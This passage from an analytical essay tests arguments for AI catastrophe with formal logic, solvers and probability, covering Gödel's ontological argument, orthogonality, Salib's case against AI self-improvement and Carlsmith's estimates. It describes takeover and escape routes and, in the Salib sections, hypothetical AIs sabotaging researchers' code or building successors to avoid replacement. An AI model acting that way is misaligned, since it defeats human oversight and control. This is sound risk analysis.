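- (2) a ≥ 2041
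- (3) if S, then b ≥ a

A solver will report that this set is consistent, but every satisfying assignment makes S false, because making S true brings back the original contradiction. The two conditionals are therefore only vacuously true, and the three premises together imply that nobody will ever build superintelligence. An argument for catastrophe that uses these premises rules out the event that is supposed to cause the catastrophe.

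We should therefore test conditional premises together with their antecedent, which here means adding S as a fourth premise and running the solver again. If the enlarged set is inconsistent, the premises rule out the situation they are meant to describe. Adding the antecedent also avoids much of the dispute about what "if" means, because Frege's and Stalnaker's accounts agree whenever the antecedent is true.

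Some antecedents can't be true together, and we have to test those one at a time. A report might predict what happens if a government builds superintelligence first and what happens if a company does. If we added both antecedents to the premise set at once, we would create a contradiction that isn't in the report.

### Countermodels

We can use the same search to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. We add the denial of the conclusion to the premises and look for an assignment that makes them all true. Any such assignment is a countermodel, and if there is none, the argument is valid. Take this example:

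- Somebody will build superintelligence, after at most nine more years of work from 2026.
- A working alignment method will be ready in 2041 at the earliest.
- Therefore, somebody will build superintelligence before the method is ready.

Let p be the total number of years that work on superintelligence pauses. The first premise then becomes b ≤ 2035 + p, and the denial of the conclusion is b ≥ a. A solver might return p = 8, b = 2043 and a = 2041. In this countermodel, governments halt the work for eight years, and the alignment method is ready two years before superintelligence.

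Every countermodel to this argument requires a pause of at least six years. We can therefore repair the argument by adding the premise that pauses will total less than six years. This premise is weaker than the running example's claim that the work does not stop, so it is easier to defend.

### The contradiction in Gödel's proof of God's existence

Automated tests of this kind have found a contradiction in a famous philosophical argument. The logician Kurt Gödel left an ontological argument, which tries to prove from concepts alone that God exists, in a manuscript dated 1970. Philosophers had discussed it since the early 1970s, but nobody noticed that its axioms contradict each other until a theorem prover called Leo-II detected the contradiction in 2013. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo reported the result in 2016 in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*.

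Gödel's argument is about "positive" properties, and a God-like being is one that has all of them. Three of his axioms clash:

- (A) For every property, either it or its opposite is positive, but not both.
- (B) If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
- (C) Necessary existence is a positive property.

The clash also depends on two definitions. A property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has. A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences must belong to something.

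Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, explain the derivation, which in simplified form runs as follows:

1. Nothing has the property of being different from itself. It is therefore vacuously true that anything with this property has every other property as well, so self-difference implies every property.
2. By Gödel's definition, self-difference is an essence of everything.
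3. If a thing had necessary existence, all its essences would have to belong to something. But self-difference can't belong to anything, so nothing can have necessary existence.
4. Because nothing can have necessary existence, it too implies every property, including self-difference. By (C) necessary existence is positive, so by (B) self-difference is positive.
5. Self-difference also implies its own opposite, self-identity, so by (B) self-identity is positive as well. This contradicts (A).

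Any two of the three axioms are consistent. A model with one possible world, containing one object, shows this. The only properties are self-identity, which the object has, and self-difference, which it lacks. Necessary existence is then the same property as self-difference, because the object has neither. If only self-identity is positive, (A) and (B) are true. If only self-difference is positive, (A) and (C) are true. If both are positive, (B) and (C) are true.

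The contradiction was harder to understand than to detect. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo describe working through Leo-II's result as time-consuming, and they had to reconstruct it in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). One earlier commentator had noticed that a property nothing could have would be an essence of everything, but had not pointed out the contradiction.

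The repair is to require that a thing have its essences. Self-difference then can't be an essence of anything, so step 2 fails. Gödel showed some notes on the argument to the logician Dana Scott in 1970. Scott included this requirement in his own version because it seemed natural, without knowing that it removed a contradiction. The requirement also appears in some of Gödel's earlier notes, and whether he left it out on purpose in 1970 is still unknown.

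The model-finding program Nitpick confirmed that the repaired axioms are consistent by finding a world with a single God-like being in which they are all true. Benzmüller and Scott also found a second repair, which keeps Gödel's definition of essence but doesn't allow self-difference to imply anything. The axioms are still hard to believe under either repair because, with the additional axiom Gödel needs to complete his proof, they imply that whatever is true is necessarily true. Few people would accept that, although Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel welcomed it.

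In the follow-up *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to help translate the work from Isabelle into Lean, another proof assistant. A program compared 548 statements in the two versions and found them identical, and Lean confirmed the contradiction.

Lean can also list every assumption a proof uses. An early version of this proof assumed that at least one individual exists, but only because an automatic simplification step had added that assumption. After Benzmüller removed it, the proof used only (A), (B), (C) and the assumption that there is at least one possible world. This last assumption is necessary because Gödel's axioms are claims about every possible world. If there were no possible worlds, the axioms would all be vacuously true, as the weakened premises of the running example are when nobody builds superintelligence.

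### Faulty translations

A proof assistant checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give the example of an AI system that translates "3/2 = 1.5" into Lean without specifying the type of number. Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers and drops the fractional part, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1. Lean will accept a proof of this unintended statement.

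Yanahama and Sannai call such an error a semantic hallucination. Other common causes are wrong definitions, missing or extra assumptions, and confusion about whether a claim applies to all cases or only some. They cite many mistranslations of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including some that confuse boundary values or leave out assumptions.

A countermodel can expose a mistranslation if the translated statement is false. For example, Georg Cantor proved that if you match each member of a set with one of its subsets, some subsets are always left over. Benzmüller and Scott deliberately mistranslated this as saying that if you match each member of one set with a member of any other, some members of the second set are left over. Nitpick found a countermodel in which each set has one member. But this test can't catch a mistranslation that happens to be true, like the one about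 3/2.

Translating premises into symbols can also create a contradiction. Suppose the running example refers to two kinds of alignment method. The second premise is about a method that researchers can prove will work, while the third is about a method that companies trust enough to use. Using the symbol a for both is equivocation, the use of one term in two senses, and it makes the premises contradict each other. With separate symbols, the premises can all be true, for example, if companies have a method they trust in 2034, somebody builds superintelligence in 2035, and researchers have their proof in 2041. The opposite mistake, using two symbols for the same thing, can hide a real contradiction. A solver can't detect either error because it works only with the symbols.

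People therefore have to check the definitions by reading them. Yanahama and Sannai built a tool that picks out the ones that can affect what a theorem means. For one theorem about random motion, the tool reduced the number of items to check from 227 to 14. In a cryptography project that depended heavily on definitions, it removed only 27 percent of the items on average. Arguments about AI risk would probably resemble the cryptography project, because their deductions are short and terms such as "aligned" and "superintelligence" need long definitions.

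Translation can be useful even if it reveals no contradiction. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) translated into Lean a large part of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well programs can learn from data, and found assumptions and details that standard textbooks had left out. The project took about 500 hours of supervised work with an AI agent and produced about 30,000 lines of code.

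### The choice of logic

Whether a conclusion follows can depend on the logic we use. Scott's version of Gödel's argument concludes that a God-like being necessarily exists. According to Benzmüller, the proof requires only one special assumption about possible worlds: if world B is possible from the standpoint of world A, then A is possible from the standpoint of B. Nitpick finds a countermodel in S4, a widely used logic that lacks this assumption, so the argument is invalid there. The contradiction in Gödel's 1970 axioms is more robust, because it arises even in K, the basic modal logic, which makes no special assumptions about how worlds are related.

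Software can also change the logic without the user noticing. Isabelle and Lean represent Gödel's logic inside a more expressive one, in which a proof can refer to a world by name. Gödel's logic has no such names, so a proof that used one might not count as a proof in his logic. In *Proofs Without Nominals*, Benzmüller (2026) checked for this problem and concluded that every result he and Scott had proved can also be proved without such names.

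Smaller conventions can matter too. Some mathematical software defines 1/0 as 0, which simplifies automatic proofs. In *Many Logics, One Methodology*, Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026) worry that later users, including AI systems, will mistake this rule for a mathematical truth.

The running example has a similar problem. In our translation, b must have a value even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. An analyst who doesn't use the symbol S might write "never" as the year 9999, which correctly makes the premise b ≥ a true when nobody builds superintelligence. But if the analyst writes "never" as 0, the premise becomes false, and the solver wrongly reports a contradiction in the weakened premise set.

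With complicated premises, a program may also fail to reach an answer. Benzmüller gave automated provers 294 statements that he had already proved, and together they proved all but 62 within a minute each. So premises may be inconsistent even if a prover finds no contradiction. To show that they are consistent, we need an assignment or a model that makes them all true. Simple comparisons of dates avoid this problem because SMT solvers can always settle them, given enough time.

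### What a simple model leaves out

Premises can pass all of these tests and still be false. Researchers may study a simplified model of the situation to find out whether what an argument describes could really happen, but the model has to contain whatever the argument depends on.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, illustrate this with a rocket aimed at the Moon. Bob predicts that it will miss because it is pointing at the Moon's current position, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to arrive before that happens. We can't check whether Bob is right using a model in which the Moon stands still, though a useful model can leave out many other details.

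They apply the same reasoning to the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. Instead, they break a typical argument for it into four steps and ask what a model would need in order to test each one:

| Step in the argument | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| People can't specify their values perfectly | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" must arise from simpler parts of the model |
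| An imperfect goal gives an AI system reasons to disrupt its environment | The system must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcomes must represent human extinction |
| A powerful enough system can get around restrictions | It must have at least one way to do so, such as copying itself, acting through others, attacking the restrictions or doing something its designers did not foresee |

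A model in which an AI system chooses between two actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails at the first step, because it assumes away the difficulty of defining harm.

To prove anything about such a model, experts must also be able to work out the AI system's best strategies. They can do this for toy problems and some versions of poker, but not for the real world. Each requirement in the table makes the model more complicated and the proof harder. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger could be real but beyond the reach of current scientific methods. They accept that a model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments.

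This difficulty limits what we can learn when a solver finds a premise set consistent. The assignment b = 2043 and a = 2041 shows that the dates fit together, but not that anybody could develop a working alignment method by 2041 or persuade every developer to wait for it. The difficulty doesn't affect the contradiction in the running example, which depends only on the order of the dates.

It is unclear whether anyone has published a machine-checked argument for AI catastrophe. Carlsmith and Bensinger state their premises in English, which a proof assistant cannot check, and Kovarik and colleagues left a formal definition of their hypothesis to future work.

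## Do the standard premises contradict one another?

Some critics claim that the case for AI catastrophe contains a logical fault. Two philosophers argue that its premises use "intelligence" in two senses. The investor Marc Andreessen objects that it describes a machine both brilliant and stupid. A law professor argues that an AI system would have as much reason as we do to fear a more powerful one, and so would not build it. To judge these charges, we can write out the premises and see what we would have to add to make them conflict.

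### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

- **Singularity claim:** There is a realistic chance of superintelligent AI, which would be out of human control.
- **Orthogonality thesis:** Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

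The second premise, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. It implies that a superintelligence could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making paperclips. Without this premise, someone could reply that a very intelligent system would also be very ethical, and so harmless even if nobody could control it.

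The thesis is only about which combinations are possible. It doesn't imply that they are all equally likely, though picturing them on a graph may suggest this. To conclude that a catastrophe is probable, one also needs an alignment premise about the goals developers will actually give their systems.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, and therefore consistent. They object that the argument equivocates on "intelligence". In the singularity claim, the word means general intelligence, since a superintelligence outdoes humans at nearly everything. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given goal. Chess computers illustrate the second sense, because they differ greatly in skill but all have the same goal.

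Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. A good soldier finds effective ways to carry out orders. A good general also has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war.

An obvious reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a superintelligence would have both. They answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of its intelligence, and that the rest could still lead it to question its goals.

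### One meaning for both premises

We could try to repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises, but Müller and Cannon think this makes the orthogonality thesis implausible. Someone raised to care only about paperclips could think it over and decide that other things matter more. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so a system that greatly outperformed humans should be able to do the same. A defender of the thesis would have to show that such a system could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would not act on the revised ones.

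If we use instrumental intelligence in both premises, the singularity claim is the doubtful one. The program AlphaZero is superhuman at board games but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that realises it would play better with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no risk of being switched off. To realise this, the computer has to consider things beyond chess, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why such a computer would never wonder whether winning at chess was worth it. An adult playing against a young child can question the goal of winning in this way and let the child win.

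Müller and Cannon make the same point with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. On the standard view, it could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than Go. They find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

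They consider two further repairs. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, so reflection on goals has nothing to discover. This would save the orthogonality thesis, but people who warn about AI would have to state and defend this assumption, and accept that human extinction is a "risk" only from the standpoint of their own values.

The other repair is to suppose the system discovers that its goal is wrong but has no motivation to change it. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both moral insight and the motivation to act on it, and Hume disagreed. Müller and Cannon reply that the assumption that the system lacks this motivation needs its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. But an argument that reached the same conclusion without the thesis would still be an argument for existential risk.

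### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replied that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A system good enough at achieving goals in the real world could turn everything into paperclips. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as something more.

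He agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since humans can. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because an AI system's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve. How often it would reflect is an open question. He disagrees about whether reflection would lead it to revise its goals.

Suppose a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for deciding which goal is better, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

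Häggström describes an exception. An even more powerful system captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor can find, unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips than refusing would.

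According to Häggström, the thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly could not have are ambiguous. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but it might not conclude that it does. More intelligence makes a system less likely to believe false claims. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal, is false. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the system might accept the claim but not care.

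This reply would fail if three disputed philosophical views were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and that learning them would compel it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He admits that his reply is partly circular, since he assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

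Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out. If it has some chance of being true, the probability of catastrophe is lower but not zero. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10 percent.

Even the Tall Order might not save humanity, because if the objectively right thing to do were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might replace humans with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

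Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with pointing out possibilities between the two extremes. Reflection might lead AI systems towards one of several stable goals, depending on where they start. The orthogonality thesis would then be too strong, but AI would still pose an existential risk if one of those goals was incompatible with human survival and developers might build a system that ended up with it.

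### The exchange with critics

After their paper appeared, the two philosophers invited criticism of it online. Several critics said that the orthogonality thesis does not limit what a system can think about, so a system could have all the supposedly inaccessible thoughts without being motivated by them. Another critic offered AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would be extremely capable but would never change its goal. The philosophers answered that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show what happens when an intelligent system does.

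A third critic objected to the words "would be out of human control", because many people who worry about AI claim only that a superintelligence *could* be. The authors agreed that the argument might not need the stronger claim. They also stressed that they had looked for a sound argument that AI poses an existential risk and had not found one, but had not tried to prove that it poses no such risk.

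During the discussion, they proposed a tighter version of the argument:

- If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, AI poses an existential risk.
- There is such a prospect.
- Therefore, AI poses an existential risk.

This is modus ponens, so it is valid. Both properties now belong to one system, and the dispute is about whether any system could have both. Someone who wants to show that none could might use these premises:

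1. A system can escape human control only if it can look beyond its task.
2. Any system that can look beyond its task can reflect on its goals.
3. Any system that can reflect on its goals would give up a goal that led to human extinction.

The three premises together contradict a fourth claim, that some system could escape human control and keep such a goal. The four form a minimal inconsistent set, so anyone who accepts the fourth has to reject at least one of the other three.

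Müller and Cannon argue for the first two premises, and Häggström could accept both. The third is much harder to defend. Critics in the online discussion pointed out that intelligent people pursue very different goals for decades, from proving Fermat's last theorem to reaching Nirvana, and that some have pursued monstrous ones. Müller and Cannon themselves weaken the third premise when they say that there are arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might accept them.

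The original charge of contradiction therefore holds against anyone who uses "intelligence" in two senses without noticing, but not against the tighter version of the argument. A critic of that version has to argue that intelligent systems tend to acquire better goals, which would make catastrophe less likely but would not make the premises contradictory.

### Clever enough to destroy the world

According to Andreessen, people who warn of AI doom imagine a system intelligent enough to destroy the world but too limited to do anything except follow a rule blindly. Roman Yampolskiy has used the term "singularity paradox" for a similar puzzle, that people fear a superintelligent machine would lack common sense.

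In the standard example, a factory owner tells an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system strips the planet of metal and then prepares to extract the iron from his blood. The objection is that a system clever enough to do this would know it wasn't what he meant.

The story implies two things:

1. The system can outwit all of humanity.
2. It does something that people do not want.

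These are consistent, since the first is about what the system can do and the second is about what it does. To get a contradiction, Andreessen needs two more premises:

3. Any system that can outwit all of humanity knows what people want.
4. Any system that knows what people want does what they want.

From (1), (3) and (4) it follows that the system does what people want, which contradicts (2). All four are needed for the contradiction.

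People who worry about AI can accept (3), because a system that defeated humanity would have to predict how people would react, and it could hardly do so without understanding what they wanted. They reject (4) because one can know what people want without caring about it. A con artist, for example, has to understand what his victims hope for, and he uses that knowledge to rob them.

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, extends the comparison with evolution. People did not stop valuing food and sex for their own sake when they learned that natural selection favoured these desires because they helped spread genes. He asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving to death in exchange for descendants who were 20 percent more fertile. The parallel is imperfect because natural selection has no wishes, but it shows that an agent can understand the process that gave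 it its goals without adopting a new goal.

"Blind rule-following" also suggests that the system is trying to obey an order it misunderstands. This fits some versions of the paperclip story, and Andreessen has a point against them, since a system that understood people so well would also understand the order. But training can give a system a goal that matches neither what its owner said nor what he wanted. Such a system might understand the order perfectly without trying to carry it out.

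Andreessen could weaken (4) to say only that systems that understand people will *usually* do what those people want. This might be true if, for instance, developers find it easy to train a system to act on its understanding of their wishes. A catastrophe would then be less likely, but the weaker premise is consistent with the other three. To support it, he would also need evidence about how training works, which the system's cleverness does not provide.

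### Salib's argument against self-improvement

Some arguments for catastrophe rely on self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could set off an "intelligence explosion". An AI system would have a reason to start one, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

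Salib, a law professor, accepts the usual premises and uses them to argue against this step. If alignment is hard, and a more capable system with different goals is dangerous to whoever builds it, then an AI system that builds one is also in danger. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would behave, without assuming that it has feelings.

He imagines a system, AI1, that makes paperclips and is considering whether to build a more capable successor, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a copy of its own reward function, each system may earn reward only for the paperclips it makes itself, in which case AI1 has created a stronger competitor for the world's metal.

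AI1 could instead arrange for both systems to share a single reward. But what a system learns to value in training can differ from what its developers rewarded, a problem called goal misgeneralization. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so it was worth collecting every key. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the system still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.

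Similarly, AI1 might have learned to value bending metal into paperclips, while AI2 might learn to value casting them in moulds. AI2 would make more paperclips, but AI1 would regard AI2 as a failure because AI1 cares about bending metal.

### Where the conflict lies

Salib's conclusion is only that self-improvement is less likely than people usually assume. To turn his argument into a contradiction, we have to make the premises stricter. Consider the first AI system that is able to improve itself:

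1. It cannot yet align a more capable successor.
2. If it cannot do this, it knows that it cannot.
3. The only way it can improve itself is to create such a successor, whether by building a new system or by retraining itself.
4. It never creates a successor that it knows it cannot align.
5. It improves itself as soon as it can.

Premises (1) and (2) imply that the system knows it cannot align a successor, so by (4) it doesn't create one. By (3), it then has no way to improve itself, which contradicts (5). If we remove any one of the five premises, the other four are consistent.

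People who believe in an intelligence explosion usually accept (5) and something like (1). A system capable of AI research would probably understand the danger, so (2) is also plausible. The conflict therefore depends on (3) and (4), which the standard argument doesn't include.

To support (1) and (2), Salib asks in what order AI systems will gain three abilities: to improve themselves, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align a successor.

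| Order of the abilities | What the system does | Danger to humans at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself until it recognises the danger, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
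| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely, because AI systems should gain easier abilities first. Most people can understand why a misaligned superintelligence would be dangerous, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems get to decide. People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment before superintelligence arrives. In the running example, this pause would have the same effect as a government halt, and superintelligence might arrive after the alignment method.

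Salib also argues that the rows where alignment comes before self-improvement are less alarming than they look. They are likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. Humans can already improve AI, so if alignment were easier, we would probably solve it soon. This argument depends on alignment being about as hard for an AI system as it is for us.

### Four replies

That assumption can be challenged, and so can premise (1), which depends on it. Humans have to give a machine goals it has never had, whereas an AI system is itself a machine that already has the right goals. It might also be able to run experiments on copies of itself or inspect its own workings more closely than we can. Salib replies that an AI system's learned goals would be spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret, so it could not simply transfer them to a successor with a different design.

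This reply works well for radical redesigns but less well for small changes, which a system could test one at a time. But if a change altered the system's goals, the altered system would have no reason to change them back, so the original would need some way to detect the problem from outside.

A system may also be able to become more capable without acquiring new goals, in which case (3) is false. It could run on faster processors, use better tools or make exact copies of itself. Salib objects that each copy might care only about the metal it bends itself, so the copies would compete. He expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere. But a system could arrange for its copies to shut down when they finish a task. And if its goal was for the world to contain more bent metal, the copies would have no reason to compete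 over which of them bent it.

Salib admits that the risk from faster hardware is relatively low. But he thinks a system might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice, and that a mind running at a much higher speed might develop new priorities. These are reasons for caution about enormous gains in speed, but they give a system little reason to turn down a few more computers.

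The third reply addresses (4). A system might build a successor it couldn't align because the alternative was worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 30 percent chance of passing on its goals to a successor. If it refuses to build one, its developers will probably replace it with a newer model, and it will have only a 10 percent chance of achieving its goals. It does better by building the successor, even though alignment will probably fail. A rapidly improving rival AI system could create the same pressure.

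Salib expects AI systems to handle such competition better than humans do. They might reveal their code to one another to prove their intentions, and exact copies could predict each other's choices. The first system able to improve itself would have no rivals with that ability, and for a while only a few systems might have it. He also suggests that they could stop humans from building stronger AI by adding bugs to researchers' code or corrupting their data. But systems that secretly sabotaged laboratories would already have escaped human control to a worrying degree, so this is a poor reason to expect safety.

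The last reply disputes none of Salib's premises. People can use AI systems to build more powerful ones, whether or not those systems would choose to do so themselves. Salib acknowledges this, and warns that humans could lose the benefit of a plateau by pushing AI beyond human ability on their own. He also mentions the danger of narrow tools that have no awareness of having goals but help people improve AI, though he doesn't count this as *self*-improvement.

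Salib's argument therefore lowers the probability that superintelligence will arrive because an AI system decides to improve itself. It has much less effect on the probability that superintelligence will arrive at all, which is the probability that matters for most arguments for catastrophe. Carlsmith's six premises, for example, don't mention self-improvement.

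## How to put probabilities on the premises

Most accusations that the standard arguments contradict themselves are really claims that some premise is unlikely. To work out how an unlikely premise affects the conclusion, we need to know how the premises' probabilities combine and how to tell when one person's probabilities are inconsistent.

### Carlsmith's calculation

If an argument needs several premises to be true together, the chain rule gives the probability that they are:

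P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and works for any number of premises. Every factor after the first supposes that all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith stated his six premises in this form, and in 2021 he put a figure on each of them:

| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Product so far | A reason for doubt |
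|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised systems might do the same work |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | Training might remove most power-seeking, and tests might expose the rest |
| 4. Some seek power and do a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller accidents may have made people careful |
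| 5. This grows until it disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The systems might create a good future |

Carlsmith's 40 percent for the fifth premise is his estimate of the chance that AI disempowers humanity if misaligned systems have already done enormous damage, not of the overall chance. He puts the probability that the first five premises are all true at 5.4 percent.

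The total also depends on the deadline. If APS systems become feasible by 2070, the same figures imply a risk of 5.1 ÷ 65, or about 8 percent.

Carlsmith asks readers to hold these numbers very lightly. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. His note on the change gives only the new total, but a change to one premise could account for it. Raising the fifth premise from 40 to 80 percent, for example, would bring the total to 10.3 percent.

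### Other routes to catastrophe

The product is the probability that all six premises are true. A catastrophe could also happen when one of them is false, so the full calculation is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe by this route) + P(catastrophe by any other route).

Carlsmith gives examples of other routes. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Researchers might build one out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Systems that fall short of his definition of APS might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, which amounts to giving catastrophe a 1 or 2 percent chance in the 95 percent of futures that don't follow his route.

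Even the larger total covers only catastrophes in which misaligned AI systems seek power. It leaves out, for example, those caused by people who use obedient AI systems to seize power or kill. If 6 futures out of 100 contain a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, 4 contain one caused by human misuse, and 1 future is in both groups, the combined risk is 9 percent, because adding 6 and 4 counts that future twice.

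### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply their way through a list of stages tend to get answers that are far too low, and he named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's account of it in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. It has three components:

- People don't update far enough when they suppose that the earlier stages have happened.
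- They overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so some of the listed events may not be necessary.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages.

The standard example is Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided the contest into six stages, including closer press scrutiny and the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage, which comes to about 2 percent for all six. Trump won the nomination the following year.

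One surprising result can't show that the estimate was wrong, because events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. The better objection is that surviving the early stages should have raised Trump's chances in the later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate has a 20 percent chance of being strong and an 80 percent chance of being weak. A strong candidate survives any stage with a probability of 90 percent, and a weak one with a probability of 40 percent. The chance of surviving the first stage is then exactly 50 percent. But weak candidates drop out quickly, so anyone still in the race is increasingly likely to be strong:

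| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving it, given survival so far | 50% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 87% |

These figures multiply to about 11 percent, seven times the answer we get by using 50 percent throughout.

The chain rule is a theorem, and it gives 11 percent here when we enter the right conditional probabilities. The error comes from the numbers people enter, or from treating the product as the probability of the outcome when there are other routes to it. Refusing to divide a claim into stages doesn't solve the problem, because people also make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story convincing and forgetting that every added detail makes it less probable. Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

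The fallacy can also make catastrophe look more likely than it is. Suppose someone argues that alignment must overcome 24 separate difficulties, and gives us a 95 percent chance of overcoming each. Our chance of overcoming them all is then only 29 percent. To reach 90 percent, we would need a 99.6 percent chance at each step, and few people feel comfortable assigning a probability that high. But if one good method would deal with most of the difficulties together, probabilities that high are justified for the later steps.

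### Soares's criticism of Carlsmith

Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks Carlsmith's estimate may be an instance of this fallacy. He argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that someone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith had offered a three-premise version of his argument as a check on the longer one, and his answer of about 5 percent lies between these figures.

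Soares also gave his own estimates for both versions. For the shorter one, he gave an 85 percent chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070, a 95 percent chance that alignment would be difficult and a 95 percent chance that catastrophe would result, which multiply to about 77 percent. For the longer one, he chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to about 69 percent. He had expected the longer list to give a lower answer, and took the gap as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy.

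But the number of steps explains little of the difference between 5 and 77 percent, since both totals come from the same three steps. Carlsmith's figures for them are 65, 35 and 20 percent, and Soares acknowledges that a gap this large must reflect real disagreement about AI. For example, Soares thinks a system that could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage could probably also kill everyone, so he expects few accidents that do that much damage and leave most people alive. He also doubts that a warning of that size would change much, and cites the world's failure to ban risky virus research after COVID-19. Carlsmith finds the virus example fairly compelling, but he thinks the backlash could be extreme if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

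Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival. Soares replies that this doesn't help, because each way to survive is then sufficient by itself, and middling probabilities push the chance of survival up towards 63 in 64. He suggests comparing the argument with one in which survival needs several things at once:

- At least twenty years to prepare (50 percent)
- A fairly easy alignment problem (75 percent)
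- A research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60 percent)

If humanity needed all three, its chance of survival would be 22.5 percent. Soares offers these figures as an illustration, not as his own view.

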